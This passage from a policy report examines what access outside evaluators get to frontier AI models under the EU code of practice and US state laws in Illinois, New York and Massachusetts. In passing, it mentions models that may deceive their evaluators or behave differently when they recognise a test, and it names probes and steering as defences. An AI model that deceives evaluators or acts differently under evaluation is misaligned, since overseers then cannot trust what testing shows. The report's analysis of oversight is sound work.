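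The definition of appropriate access is therefore crucial. Charnock and colleagues interpret the code as allowing three standards: black-box access with minimal information meets current best practice, grey-box access matches the state of the art, and white-box access belongs to more innovative approaches. A company could use that reading to justify withholding full access to activations. But the code also requires evaluations to be at least state of the art and to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. If steering or probes became a standard defence against evaluation awareness, a company would find it harder to argue that access to them wasn't appropriate. Apollo and AVERI want governments to define appropriate access in guidelines.

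Appendix 3.5 of the code also bars signatories from undermining an external evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs or outputs without the evaluator's express permission. This would help an evaluator reuse secret test cases after an update, although the evaluator would still have to trust the company or find a way to check.

A signatory doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find anyone qualified. In that case, it must take the resulting uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An evaluator with enough access to reach unreleased weights could face a background check, because Appendix 3.5 leaves the code's rules on insider threats in place.

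The requirements are narrower after release. Measure 3.5 of the code, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with any available chains of thought. It doesn't mention activations or gradients. If evaluators follow the measure's conditions, a company generally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days.

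The code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. These powers belong to the Commission and don't give a private evaluator such as METR a right to enter a company.

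### What US state laws add

US state laws add a duty to undergo outside audits but don't give outsiders an explicit right to access a model's activations. The strongest is the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. It will require large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will assess whether the company has complied with the act and how well its internal controls work, which is different from testing whether a model is deceptive.

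The auditor's access could still be broad. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which the Senate adopted in May, grants the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to review material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The amendment doesn't mention activations or gradients. The auditor might need them if a company promised in its published safety framework to monitor its agents with a probe, because the auditor would then have to check whether the company kept that promise, though documents and alarm logs might be enough for that check.

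California and New York have no such audit requirement, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). New York's RAISE Act originally contained one, but lawmakers dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). At the federal level, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that CAISI work with developers on standards for secure outside access, including to activations, and that Congress consider requiring such access and funding independent evaluators.

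Massachusetts could go further than Illinois by requiring tests of the models themselves. Under a provision that the state Senate has approved, developers of the most capable models would have to let independent evaluators test them for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*), but the House version of the bill doesn't include it. The two chambers were still negotiating in early December, and the bill will expire if they don't pass a common version by 5 January 2027.
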